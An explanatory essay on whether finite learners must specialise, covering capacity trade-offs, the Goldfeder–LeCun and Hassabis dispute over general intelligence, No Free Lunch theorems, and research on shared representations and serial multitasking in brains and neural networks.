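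*against the burden of knowledge*, a forum post, argues that knowledge does not simply pile up, because new discoveries often replace old knowledge and can reduce how much a newcomer has to learn. For example, chemists no longer need to study alchemy, which chemistry replaced. The post also cites Einstein's replacement of Newton's mechanics, but this is a poor example because physics students still learn Newton's mechanics before relativity. The objection shows that the burden need not grow in every field. But if replacement generally kept pace with accumulation, it would be harder to explain why inventors start later than they used to.

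Becker and Murphy add that general knowledge can encourage people to specialise. In their model, it makes time spent learning any particular skill more productive, so people gain more from concentrating on a few skills. In the square-root example, doubling the contribution of general knowledge to output raises the best team size from 25 to 100. They point out that probably no more than 15 per cent of American doctors were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with more than 75 per cent by the late twentieth.

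### When the limit is capacity instead of time

A learner with unlimited time could still run out of room to represent what it needs to know. Turner, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, studied when such a limit makes one goal interfere with another. They left learning out of their model and asked how well an agent could possibly act if it can hold only a limited amount of information about its situation.

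In the simplest case, an agent in a corridor wants two rewards. If both are to its right, it can get them by always moving right. If they are at opposite ends, it has to know when to turn round, which takes one bit of information. An agent with less capacity than that can get only one reward.

To make this precise, let *S* be the agent's true situation and *S*′ its compressed internal version. Turner and colleagues look for the compression that lets the agent imitate the best possible behaviour most closely. The remaining error, when the agent has a capacity of *R* bits, is

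*D*(*R*) = min E[KL(π_best(*S*) ‖ π(*S*′))], subject to *I*(*S*; *S*′) ≤ *R*.

Here π_best is the probability of each action under the best policy, and π is the same for the limited agent. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from π_best, and E is the average over situations. *I* is the number of bits the compressed version retains about the true situation. The minimum is over all ways of compressing the situation.

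The researchers applied this to an agent at the centre of a grid of nine squares. A goal appears in one of two places, and the agent's situation includes the goal's location. With enough capacity, the agent reaches either goal efficiently. With too little, it concentrates on the nearer goal, and does so more strongly when that goal also appears more often. If the goals are equally easy to reach and equally common, it instead hedges by moving towards each with a probability of one half.

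So a shortage of capacity leads to specialisation only when one goal is more rewarding than the other. However, the hedging may depend partly on how the researchers score the agent. Their measure, KL divergence, grows without limit as the agent's chance of taking an action the best policy requires approaches zero, so it heavily penalises an agent that ignores one goal entirely. Judged by success rate on a single move, always going up does as well as tossing a coin, since both succeed half the time when the goal is equally likely to be above or below.

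The time budget gives a similar result without that scoring rule. Suppose a learner must take jobs as they come, and 70 per cent are of one kind and 30 per cent of another. On the original curve, a learner with 10,000 hours does best by giving about 5,850 to the common kind and 4,150 to the rare one. A learner with less than about 1,700 hours should give them all to the common kind. If the two kinds were equally common, an equal split would be best however short the time. The learner therefore specialises here only when time is short and the rewards are unequal.

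Turner and colleagues also found that the overlap between goals matters. When the goals are at opposite edges of the grid, one bit is almost enough, because the agent only needs to know which of two directions to take. With less, it does very badly. When the goals are in adjacent corners, the agent needs more information to behave perfectly, but an agent with very little capacity does better than it would with opposite goals, because some moves bring it closer to both.

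Del Giudice and Crespi (2018) point out in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition* that a flexible system may use more resources, such as time and energy, instead of performing worse. In the time-budget model, a learner with 100,000 hours could reach 0.993 in all ten crafts. That learner counts as a successful generalist unless the extra 90,000 hours had a better use, in which case the learner was wasteful.

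In the model so far, specialists already know which craft to choose. Del Giudice and Crespi also discuss what learners lose by having to explore first. This loss can be small. A learner who tries ten crafts for 100 hours each and then spends the remaining 9,000 hours on the best one still reaches 0.989. Learners can therefore explore quite widely before specialising, if 100 hours are enough to recognise a suitable craft.

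### The assumptions behind the result

Specialists have an advantage in these examples only if each learner counts as a separate system with its own budget of hours. If a team of ten counts as one system, it has 100,000 hours and can master all ten crafts.

The model also assumes that there is no transfer between tasks, so an hour spent on one craft neither helps nor harms the others.

Finally, every learner has to acquire each skill from scratch. If the ten specialists could copy their skills to one another, each would have all ten at 0.993 after only 10,000 hours of study. They might still do one task at a time, but they would no longer have to give up one skill to gain another.

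## The dispute over whether any finite system can be general

The hours of study in these examples could be replaced by any limited resource. A system that learned a hundred tasks at once would still have to divide its memory, energy and computing power among them. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue on these grounds that no finite system can be truly general, whether it handles tasks one at a time or together.

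### Why people might only seem general

According to Goldfeder and colleagues, people call human intelligence general for two reasons. An ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, walking and reasoning about abstractions, and humanity can train people for almost any job. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both reasons circular, because people who give them measure human generality by what humans can do.

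Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player of all time, is much weaker than programs that are no longer particularly hard to write. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports on a December 2025 podcast in which LeCun blames human memory, which he thinks is too small to search the tree of possible moves. On this view, evolution prepared people for survival and left them poor at much else. That would explain Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is hard for people and easy for computers.

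LeCun also argues that people don't notice how narrow they are because they are general across all the problems they can imagine, and there are many they cannot imagine (remarks from the podcast, quoted in Fast Company, 2025). Goldfeder and colleagues call these blind spots.

Chess is a strange example of a blind spot, since everyone knows that computers play it better, and people wrote the programs. Nobody can give an example of a real blind spot, because it would be a problem nobody can think of. But it is possible to count how many problems a system must miss. Suppose each problem consists of answering yes or no based on 60 yes-or-no features. The features can combine in 2⁶⁰ ways, or about 10¹⁸, and each problem assigns an answer to every combination, so there are 2 to the power 2⁶⁰ possible problems. A system with 10¹⁵ bits of memory has at most 2 to the power 10¹⁵ different states, so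 it can represent only a minuscule fraction of them.

Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore right that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions. However, almost every problem in this count is a list of a billion billion answers with no pattern, like a record of coin tosses, and there is no obvious reason to want to solve one. The blind spots that matter are problems with patterns that human brains are badly suited to finding, and counting functions doesn't show how many of those there are.

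Their argument that endless tasks would leave almost no energy for each has a similar gap, because the tasks may share lessons, as the ten crafts did. Suppose a system has an amount of energy *E* for *n* tasks, spends an amount *c* of it on lessons that help with all of them, and divides the rest equally. Each task then benefits from

*c* + (*E* − *c*)/*n*,

which approaches *c* instead of zero as *n* grows. If half the energy goes on common lessons, no task ever benefits from less than half, however many tasks there are. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves accept that a system needs generic knowledge if it is to specialise in a wide range of tasks.

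Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that competition favours specialisation. They expect buyers to abandon AI models that are too costly or inaccurate in the areas that matter and to choose better-matched ones, much as markets eliminate firms that fall below the standard their customers expect. Similarly, in ecology, a generalist organism has traits that suit several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them, so natural selection tends to favour organisms that fit their local conditions closely.

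Competition rewards fit, but the environment determines whether a specialist or a generalist fits better. A publisher that needs only translations will want the best translator, while a small office may prefer one assistant that can translate, keep accounts and write letters. As a counterexample from human history, a commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, points out that people learned to specialise in chemical engineering and programming before evolution produced any specialised intelligence for those fields.

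Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to give up artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a goal. They object that some definitions of AGI require the impossible, such as strong performance in every computable environment, and that under others a system counts as general when it only matches humans. They propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", the ability to learn to outdo humans at anything humans can do and to learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. LeCun also called adaptability the hallmark of true intelligence in a speech in India in February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

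Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to measure how fast a system learns, because testing everything it can do would require an endless list of tests. But someone still has to choose the tasks, and a system might learn languages quickly and physical skills slowly. The definition covers only useful tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful. If most things people care about count as useful, a system that met the definition would have a wide enough range that many people would call it general.

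### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem. In their summary, no single general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem. David Wolpert published the first of several theorems known by this name in the 1990s. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives a more exact version, in which all algorithms perform equally when every possible problem is equally likely.

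Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate this with a breakfast example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Someone eats a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings. Before each bowl, they predict whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how the earlier bowls tasted. There are eight possible histories. The table gives the number of wrong predictions under three rules. The second and third rules both predict a tasty bowl on the first morning, because there is no previous bowl to go by.

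| History | Always predict tasty | Predict the same as yesterday | Predict the opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A rule has to make a prediction for each of seven possible pasts (no bowls yet, T, N, TT, TN, NT and NN), so there are 2⁷, or 128, possible rules. Each makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three and three mistakes in the last, for an average of 1.5. They all have the same average because, whatever has happened so far, the next bowl is tasty in exactly half of the remaining histories, so any prediction is wrong in half of them.

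The general version works in the same way. Let there be *m* possible inputs, each with a correct answer of yes or no. A problem *f* fixes all the answers, so there are 2ᵐ problems. An algorithm *A* sees the correct answers for some of the inputs and predicts the others. If *e*(*A*, *f*) is the fraction of these predictions that are wrong, then for every algorithm

(1/2ᵐ) Σ_f *e*(*A*, *f*) = 1/2.

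The theorem counts only inputs the algorithm has not yet seen, and it weights all problems equally. Wolpert proved a similar result for search, where an algorithm tries one option after another to find the best.

Goldfeder and colleagues summarise a version closer to another theorem in the family. It says that for every learning algorithm, there is some problem on which it will probably do badly, even though a different algorithm would get everything right. The theorem doesn't require all problems to be equally likely, but it also doesn't show that anyone will ever meet the bad problem.

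Neither theorem shows that specialists do better than generalists. A specialised algorithm is still an algorithm, so it also averages one half over all problems. The averaging theorem does show that an algorithm which beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others. Predicting the same as yesterday works well when the oatmeal is consistent and badly when it alternates. Someone whose oatmeal never alternates gets the benefit of the rule without this drawback.

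The theorem also has nothing to do with energy, although Goldfeder and colleagues present their energy argument as another way of framing it. The theorem holds even for algorithms with unlimited memory and computing power, because the data contain no information about unseen cases. More energy would help a system that had too little for all its tasks, but it would not help a system predict coin tosses.

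Stuart Armstrong argued in a 2014 post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, that the theorems are uninteresting because nobody needs an intelligence that does well in all environments, only one that does well in most. But if all logically possible environments count equally, the theorems rule out doing well in most of them too. Over 100 breakfasts, any given rule gets at least 60 predictions right in only about 3 per cent of the possible histories. Armstrong's argument works if "most environments" means most of those a system is likely to meet.

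### Real problems have patterns

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that giving every problem equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under that assumption, which hardly anyone believes, the hundredth breakfast would be as likely to be bad as good even after 99 tasty ones in a row.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tried to measure how far real problems differ from random ones. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself. If *K*(*x*) is the complexity of a random string *x* of *n* bits, then

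P(*K*(*x*) ≤ *n* − *k*) ≤ 2¹⁻ᵏ.

With *k* = 21, this means that fewer than one string in a million has a program at least 21 bits shorter than itself.

Real data are very different. The researchers trained neural networks on sets of pictures and on tables of data, and used them to compress the correct answers. If a network predicts most of the answers, the compressed file needs to contain only the network and corrections for its mistakes. For most of the tables and both sets of pictures, this file was much smaller than the plain list of answers, so the answers had patterns that networks could find.

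But the problems could still have different patterns, each of which needed its own specialist. To test this, the researchers took a type of network designed for pictures and gave it tables about subjects such as airline delays, turning each row into a small image with one pixel per column. Networks of this type look for patterns among neighbouring pixels. Such patterns mean nothing in these images, yet the networks still predicted well. The researchers attribute this to a general preference for simple solutions. The result is good evidence that a specialised design can work far outside its own field, but it doesn't show that the design works as well there as one made for tables.

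They found the same preference in language models. They generated number sequences from short formulas (for example, n × (n + 2), starting from n = 0, gives 0, 3, 8, 15) and measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially as the formula became more complex. Even untrained networks gave higher probabilities to simple, repetitive sequences, so some of the preference comes from their design.

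Wolpert would not accept that patterns in the world are enough. He says that his theorems never recommended treating all problems as equally likely, and that showing they are not equally likely does not establish which algorithm to use. An algorithm's expected performance depends on how well it matches the actual problems:

expected performance = Σ_f P(*f*) × (performance of *A* on *f*).

In the oatmeal example, suppose TTT and NNN each have a probability of 0.3 and the other six histories share the remaining 0.4 equally. Predicting the same as yesterday then averages 1.03 mistakes, and predicting the opposite averages 1.97. If TNT and NTN each have a probability of 0.3 instead, the two averages swap. Both distributions are equally far from uniform, so non-uniformity alone does not favour either rule.

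Goldblum and colleagues need to show that real problems tend to be simple and that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and they offer evidence for both claims. The evidence comes from problems that people have already tried, so applying it to new ones is a kind of induction, and Wolpert has criticised earlier work of this sort for merely assuming that simple problems are more likely. This objection is serious if the aim is to prove that learning must work, but it matters less for deciding whether to specialise, because specialists also have to assume that the future will resemble the past.

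According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, the theorem shows only that no algorithm can learn everything from data alone. Every learner needs prior assumptions, known as an inductive bias. But they point out that many standard algorithms take these assumptions as an input. The same procedure can learn about weather or disease if someone supplies a suitable set of hypotheses for each.

One might reply that the specialist knowledge then lies with the person who chooses the hypotheses. Goldblum and colleagues think a machine can often make this choice by trying many models and keeping the one that predicts best on examples set aside for the purpose. They calculate that if a machine used 20,000 such examples to pick the best of 100 million models, its estimate of that model's error rate would have a more than 99 per cent chance of being off by less than 3.4 percentage points.

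They also combined two image-recognition networks, one better with small amounts of data and the other with large amounts. The combination favoured the simpler network unless the data supported using the other, and it did well with both small and large amounts of data. However, training both networks took more computing than training either alone. The argument from finite energy can therefore still apply to a broad system that escapes the No Free Lunch theorem in this way.

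### General and universal intelligence

In December 2025, two months before Goldfeder and colleagues published their paper, Hassabis replied to LeCun and accused him of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", according to The Decoder. Goldfeder and colleagues define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis accepted that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree around the problems it is learning to solve, and he did not claim that people have universal intelligence.

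Hassabis used "general intelligence" in a weaker sense, which he explained in terms of Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that follows a finite list of rules and writes on a tape that never runs out. With the right rules, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Hassabis considers human brains and foundation models (large AI models) to be approximate Turing machines, and argues that a general system of this kind could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

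Hassabis thinks LeCun should consider the invention of chess rather than how well people play it. Carlsen doesn't play perfectly, because his memory and his time for each move are limited. But Hassabis finds it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, as well as science and the Boeing 747.

The chess example is a good answer to the claim that people can only do what evolution prepared them for. The appeal to Turing machines is less convincing. A programmable computer is also an approximate Turing machine, but it doesn't learn anything until someone writes a learning program for it. Being able to run every program is different from being able to find the right one by learning, and Hassabis's argument depends on the second.

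Ignoring time also makes the standard very easy to meet. With enough paper and patience, a person could carry out a chess program's instructions by hand and beat Carlsen. If the program examined ten million positions before each move and the person took one minute per position, the first move would take 19 years. Kevin Kelly made this objection in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. He argued that all computation is equivalent only for machines with infinite memory and time, which no real machine has.

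Goldfeder and colleagues give much the same reply. They doubt that human brains are approximately equivalent to Turing machines, but argue that it wouldn't matter if they were, because people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also deny confusing the two terms, since they think humans lack both kinds of intelligence.

Memory limits affect AI models too. Goldblum and colleagues, who otherwise favour general systems, note that transformers, the design behind most language models, can process only a limited amount of text at once and so are not fully equivalent to Turing machines. External storage would relax this limit, as paper does for a person. A Turing machine also has only a finite set of rules, and gets its power from its unlimited tape. But looking things up takes time, so external storage helps more with the shortage of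 memory than with the shortage of time.

### How much of the dispute is about words?

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Hassabis accepts that finite systems specialise to some degree, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that humans can quickly learn a wide range of impressive things. Goldfeder and colleagues call human abilities narrow compared with all possible problems, while Hassabis calls them general compared with what one might expect from a hunter-gatherer's brain. Both descriptions can be true, just as a library of a million books is large for a town but tiny compared with the number of books that people could write.

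Hassabis and LeCun also agree about current AI. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that AI systems at the time were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026), and LeCun has long said that language models alone will not reach it.

Hassabis's use of "general" is closer to ordinary usage. A general store doesn't sell everything, and a general practitioner can't treat every disease. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. A person can have this ability and still be bad at chess. Fast Company reports that other critics of LeCun make the same point by comparing people with calculators, which are superb at one thing and useless at everything else.

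But choosing this definition doesn't settle how much performance a system loses on each task by being general. Kelly argued that a mind that did everything could not do each thing as well as specialised agents, and compared it to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs adequately and none very well. This is plausible when the general and specialised systems have the same resources. It is less obvious when the general system is much bigger, since a large general hospital may treat broken legs better than a small clinic that does nothing else.

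Armstrong's post includes a simple model of the trade-off between generality and power. Suppose an AI has scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and its power is the three scores multiplied together. Suppose systems with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all take the same effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised system is the most powerful, even though multiplying the scores penalises any weakness.

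The result depends entirely on which systems a given effort can produce. If the same effort could also produce (15, 15, 15), that system would have a power of 3,375 and the generalist would win. Armstrong also considers combining the specialists (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) in one brain. If they interfered with each other and produced (21, 21, 5), the power would be only 2,205, less than either had alone. If they combined without any loss, they would produce (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. Armstrong offered these numbers as possibilities and remained convinced that general intelligence could exist.

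Experiments can test, with real rather than invented scores, whether a system that covers more tasks does worse on each. One could train a specialist on a single task and a generalist of the same size on that task and many others, using the same total amount of computing for each. Goldfeder and colleagues predict that the specialist will do better on the shared task. They cite the success of AlphaFold, which specialises in predicting protein shapes, and evidence of negative transfer. They add that models which route each input to only some of their parameters get their breadth by specialising internally.

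However, someone who needs ten tasks done would have to build ten specialists, so a fairer test gives the generalist as much computing and memory as all ten combined. Each task then has the same resources it would have in a specialist, so the energy argument is no longer a reason to expect the generalist to do worse. It will do worse only if the tasks interfere with each other, and it may do better if learning one task helps with another.

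Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure how quickly a system learns new tasks. This requires a different test, in which the generalist and the specialist both face a task that is new to them. When the ten crafts had lessons in common, each craft after the first took much less time to learn. Similarly, a generalist AI might be worse than a specialist at the specialist's own task but learn new tasks faster.

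## Whether shared knowledge is what forces serial work

Tasks that draw on the same knowledge take less time to learn if the learner stores that knowledge once and uses it for every task. The cognitive scientists Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen, with several colleagues, argue that this sharing forces people to do one thing at a time, because two tasks that rely on the same stored knowledge interfere with each other when done together.

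If Musslick and Cohen are right, a system has to work serially because it has learned many things and shares knowledge between them. A system that knew only a few unrelated tasks could do them all at once. The bottleneck argument would then have cause and effect reversed, since it holds that working serially limits a system to learning only a few things well.

### How a third task gets in the way

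*Topological limits to the parallel processing capability of network architectures* (Petri and Musslick, 2021) contrasts two old explanations of why people do demanding tasks one at a time. One is that the tasks all need a central mechanism with limited capacity. The other is that tasks compete for shared representations, and the brain's control mechanisms make them wait to prevent collisions. A traffic light similarly holds cars back because roads cross, not because the light can handle only one car. Collisions might be rare in a system as large as the brain, which would weaken the second explanation, so Petri and Musslick used graph theory, the mathematics of networks, to find out how rare they would be.

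In their model, a task connects one kind of input to one kind of output. Naming a colour, for example, connects colour to speech. Each kind of input and output can be drawn as a point, or node, and each task as a line, or edge, between its input and output. Two tasks conflict directly if they share a node. Someone who sees the word "red" in blue ink cannot read the word aloud and name the ink at the same time, because both tasks need speech.

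Two tasks can also conflict without sharing a node, if a third task connects the input of one to the output of the other. Suppose someone has to name the colour of an object and press a key to indicate its shape. These tasks have different inputs and outputs, but the person has also learned to press keys to indicate colours. When a red triangle appears, the person has to process its colour to say "red" and prepare to press a key for its shape, which together activate the learned connection from colour to keys. If red means the left key and a triangle means the right one, the person may press the left key by mistake.

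Three inputs (colour, shape and texture) and three outputs (speaking, pressing a key and pointing) give nine possible tasks. Someone with a voice and two free hands could physically do three at once, such as naming the colour, pressing a key for the shape and pointing for the texture. But if the person has learned all nine tasks using shared representations, they can do only one at a time. Naming the colour conflicts directly with the four other tasks that use colour or speech. The remaining four use neither, but each is connected to naming the colour by a third task. So all eight other tasks conflict with naming the colour, and the same reasoning applies to each of the nine tasks.

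The person could do more tasks at once if they had learned fewer. Two tasks that share no node can be done together only if the person has learned neither of the two tasks that connect them. The person must therefore leave at least two of the nine tasks unlearned to do two at once, and six to do three at once.

| Tasks learned | Most tasks the person can do at once, if they choose well which to learn |
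|---|---|
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 to 7 | 2 |
| 8 or 9 | 1 |

Storing a separate representation of the input for every task would also avoid the conflicts. The person would then have nine representations instead of three, and could do three tasks at once despite knowing all nine. However, learning to recognise colours in order to name them would no longer help with learning to press keys for them. Broad learning therefore forces serial work in this example only when the tasks share representations.

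The model's parallel capacity is the size of the largest set of tasks with no conflicts between them. Petri and Musslick tested this on 400 small neural networks, each trained on between 4 and 30 tasks. Accuracy dropped as soon as a network had to do more tasks at once than the model predicted it could. They had fixed some connections so that tasks with the same input had to share a representation, which makes the result less surprising. But they report that the predictions also held when the networks were free to learn their own representations.

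### Does a bigger network help?

The largest set of compatible tasks grows in proportion to the size of the network, but this applies only to the best possible choice of tasks. The tasks that arise together in everyday life may not be compatible, so Petri and Musslick also asked how many tasks a network could do at once if the tasks came up at random.

Suppose any two tasks conflict with probability *q*. A set of *m* tasks contains *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so if we treat the pairs as independent, the probability that none of them conflict is

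P(*m*) = (1 − *q*)^(*m*(*m* − 1)/2).

This is a simplified version of their formula. If *q* is 0.2, two random tasks are compatible 80 per cent of the time, three 51 per cent, five 11 per cent, and ten less than once in 20,000 attempts. When one failure ruins everything, as in juggling, the expected number of tasks completed is *m* × P(*m*). This is 1 for a single task, 1.6 for two, 1.54 for three and 1.05 for four, so attempting two is best. When failures are independent, as in driving while listening to a conversation, attempting more tasks still helps, but each extra task adds less than the last.

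The formula does not include the network's size, so a network that knew a hundred times as many tasks would do no better if the same proportion of task pairs conflicted.

Suppose instead that each task conflicts with about 20 others however many tasks the network knows. With 100 tasks, *q* is about 0.2, and a random set of up to three tasks has at least an even chance of being compatible. With 10,000 tasks, *q* is 0.002 and the limit rises to 26. A bigger network therefore helps in this case, but knowing 100 times as many tasks lets it do only about nine times as many at once. Petri and Musslick describe the effect of size here as weak. Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether new skills mostly reuse what the system already knows or mostly add new representations.

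Capacity also depends on how conflicts are distributed among tasks. For the same average number of conflicts, a network can do more tasks at once if a few of them have most of the conflicts, because the others can then run together fairly freely. *A graph theoretic approach to multitasking*, a mathematical paper on the same problem, proves that capacity trades off against the average number of connections per node, whatever the network's architecture. The trade-off extends to networks with more layers, but networks with locally sparse connections can still multitask well.

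*Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (Petri, Musslick and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that the model treats interference as all or nothing and equal in both directions. Real interference is often partial and stronger in one direction. For example, a mismatched colour word makes people much slower to name the ink, while the ink hardly affects how fast they read the word. A model that counts every overlap as a complete conflict may therefore underestimate how much a system can do at once.

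### A drone with four tasks

The networks in these tests were small and their tasks artificial. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (Ravi, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) looked for the same trade-off in a deeper network that processed images. The network controlled a simulated drone flying over an ocean with whales, dolphins, orcas and boats. It received a GPS position and a camera image, and could report either where an object was in the image or what kind of object it was. Pairing each input with each output gave four tasks. With two outputs, the network could in principle do two tasks at once, such as using the GPS position to report where an object should be while using the image to report what kind it is. But the graph model predicts that a network that has learned all four tasks with shared representations can do only one at a time.

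In the first experiment, the researchers set how many of the network's internal units the tasks shared, from none to all. The more units the tasks shared, the faster the network learned and the more errors it made when doing two tasks at once. Even networks with no deliberate overlap made some extra errors, so the researchers had not controlled every source of interference.

In the second experiment, the networks learned their own representations. Some trained on only one task at a time, while others spent up to 90 per cent of their training doing two at once. All of them received the same examples in the same order. Networks trained more on multitasking learned more slowly, but their representations of different tasks became less alike, which reduces interference. In at least one condition, the extra errors from multitasking disappeared.

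This experiment is more informative than the first because the researchers did not impose the separation. All the networks began with a bias towards sharing, and practising two tasks at once led them to separate the tasks. When a network is trained on one task at a time, interference between tasks never hurts its performance during training, so it does not learn to separate them and can end up able to perform only one at a time.

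In machine learning, "multi-task learning" usually means training one network on many tasks, which it may still perform one at a time. The networks trained to perform only one task at a time were therefore doing multi-task learning, although they were the worst at multitasking, or performing several tasks at once.

### When faster learning is worth the wait

A learner that shares representations between tasks becomes competent sooner but then has to do the tasks one at a time. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long it will use its skills and how much it loses by waiting. Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020) worked out the best trade-off in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*.

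In their model, a learner faces a series of rounds, each with *n* tasks to do. Every success earns one point if the learner does the tasks together. If it does them in turn, the second task earns only 1 − *C*, the third 1 − 2*C* and so on, where *C* is the cost of waiting. Let *S*_shared be the learner's chance of success on a task with shared representations, added up over all the rounds, and let *S*_separate be the same total with separate ones. Both totals can give later rounds less weight. The two strategies are equally good when

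*C* = 2E[*n*](1 − *S*_separate/*S*_shared) / E[*n*(*n* − 1)],

where E is the average over rounds. If waiting costs less than this, sharing is better.

The researchers' main example has 1,000 rounds. Seventy per cent have one task, 10 per cent have two, 10 per cent have three and 10 per cent have four, so E[*n*] is 1.6 and E[*n*(*n* − 1)] is 2. Suppose the learner becomes competent after about 200 rounds with shared representations and after 400 with separate ones, which leaves about 800 good rounds with sharing and 600 without. Sharing then breaks even when the second task in a round loses 1.6 × (1 − 600/800), or 0.4, of its value. Sagiv and colleagues calculate that this figure rises to about 0.75 if the learner also gives somewhat less weight to later rounds, so sharing is better even if the second task loses almost three quarters of its value.

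Sharing becomes less worthwhile over a longer run. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner would have 9,800 good rounds with shared representations and 9,600 with separate ones. If future rounds count as much as present ones, the break-even penalty for waiting falls to about 0.03, so sharing is better only if the penalty is almost zero. Sharing is also less worthwhile when tasks arrive together more often. If all 1,000 rounds had four tasks, the break-even penalty would be about 0.17 instead of 0.4.

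Sagiv and colleagues conclude that people's limited ability to multitask may come from "the fact that time in life is finite". On their account, finite time makes a learner share what it learns between tasks, and this sharing forces it to work serially. In the bottleneck argument, the learner is already serial, and finite time makes it specialise.

The researchers assumed these learning curves instead of deriving them from real networks. They also assumed that practice with shared representations does nothing to help the learner develop separate ones. If it does help, the best strategy may be to start with shared representations, then separate the tasks that often come up together. That would fit learning to drive, which takes all of a person's attention at first and much less later.

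Ravi and colleagues tested a similar choice with the drone. Its program was not told the size of the penalty for working serially and had to estimate from experience which kind of training would earn more over 5,000 rounds. The program chose serial training less often as the penalty rose, and usually earned nearly as much as the better of the two fixed strategies. It did worst when the two strategies were hard to tell apart. When the researchers added noise to the drone's inputs, serial training became more attractive, perhaps because sharing information between tasks is more useful when each input is unreliable.

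### Does this explain why people work serially?

The account explains why a person's spoken response can delay a foot movement, since tasks that use different parts of the body can still conflict if they share representations in the brain. It also explains why practice reduces the delay, if practising two tasks together separates their representations. Sagiv and colleagues cite some evidence from brain research that training does this.

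Petri and colleagues also consider why the brain didn't evolve to keep all its tasks separate. They argue that it does separate some, such as regulating the many systems that keep the body stable, but that for planning and language it gains more from sharing between tasks, which helps people learn quickly and apply what they know to new cases.

The account can explain too much. An adult can learn within minutes to press a key, say a word or tap a foot in response to almost anything. If every such connection counts as a task, the account implies that almost any two tasks conflict and that people should hardly be able to do anything in parallel. If two tasks prove compatible, a defender can say that they must have separate representations. This is nearly as circular as saying that people have a limited ability to multitask because their capacity is limited.

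To avoid circular reasoning, researchers would have to measure how much two tasks overlap before testing whether people can do them together. Petri and Musslick's method makes this possible in principle. It records a network's activity during each task separately, uses the similarities to draw the graph, and predicts which tasks will conflict. They suggest applying it to recordings of brain activity. If its predictions of which pairs of tasks people can combine were more accurate than predictions based on the difficulty of each task, that would be strong evidence for the account.

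### Evidence from large AI models

Some of the best evidence that shared representations cause interference in larger networks comes from models that process both images and text, which often make mistakes when a picture contains several objects. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) found that several of them described scenes with up to about five objects accurately but did much worse with more. They also did worse when the objects had more features in common. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of remembering a red square and a blue circle as a red circle. A system can make this mistake if it represents colours and shapes separately and reuses those representations for every object. Representing objects this way also lets it understand combinations it has never seen.

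*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) examined the cause more directly. When the researchers asked a model to find a green T, it attended mainly to objects that were green or a T. They then studied a model trained to list the coordinates of each object before counting them. This model attended to one object at a time, although nobody had trained its internal attention. When the researchers replaced its attention to one object with its attention to another further down the list, the model continued from the later object and skipped those in between. Training other models to list coordinates in this way eliminated these errors.

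This supports the mechanism that Musslick and Cohen propose, in models far larger than the ones they started with. Shared representations caused interference, and working serially removed it. However, the models handled several objects in a single task, while Musslick and Cohen's account is about doing several tasks at once.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) came closer to testing this. Dai and Fan measured how long a row of identical symbols a model could count correctly, first alone and then while also carrying out a second task. They tried several second tasks on both Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Following a chain of links from item to item reduced Claude's limit to 67 per cent of its usual value. Applying a rule to a grid reduced Gemini's to 81 per cent, but a simple task of similar length reduced it to 91 per cent, and Dai and Fan could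 not reliably distinguish the two results. The other second tasks lowered the limit no more than the simple ones did. Dai and Fan point out that even the clearer result, from Claude, does not show that counting and the second task draw on a shared resource.

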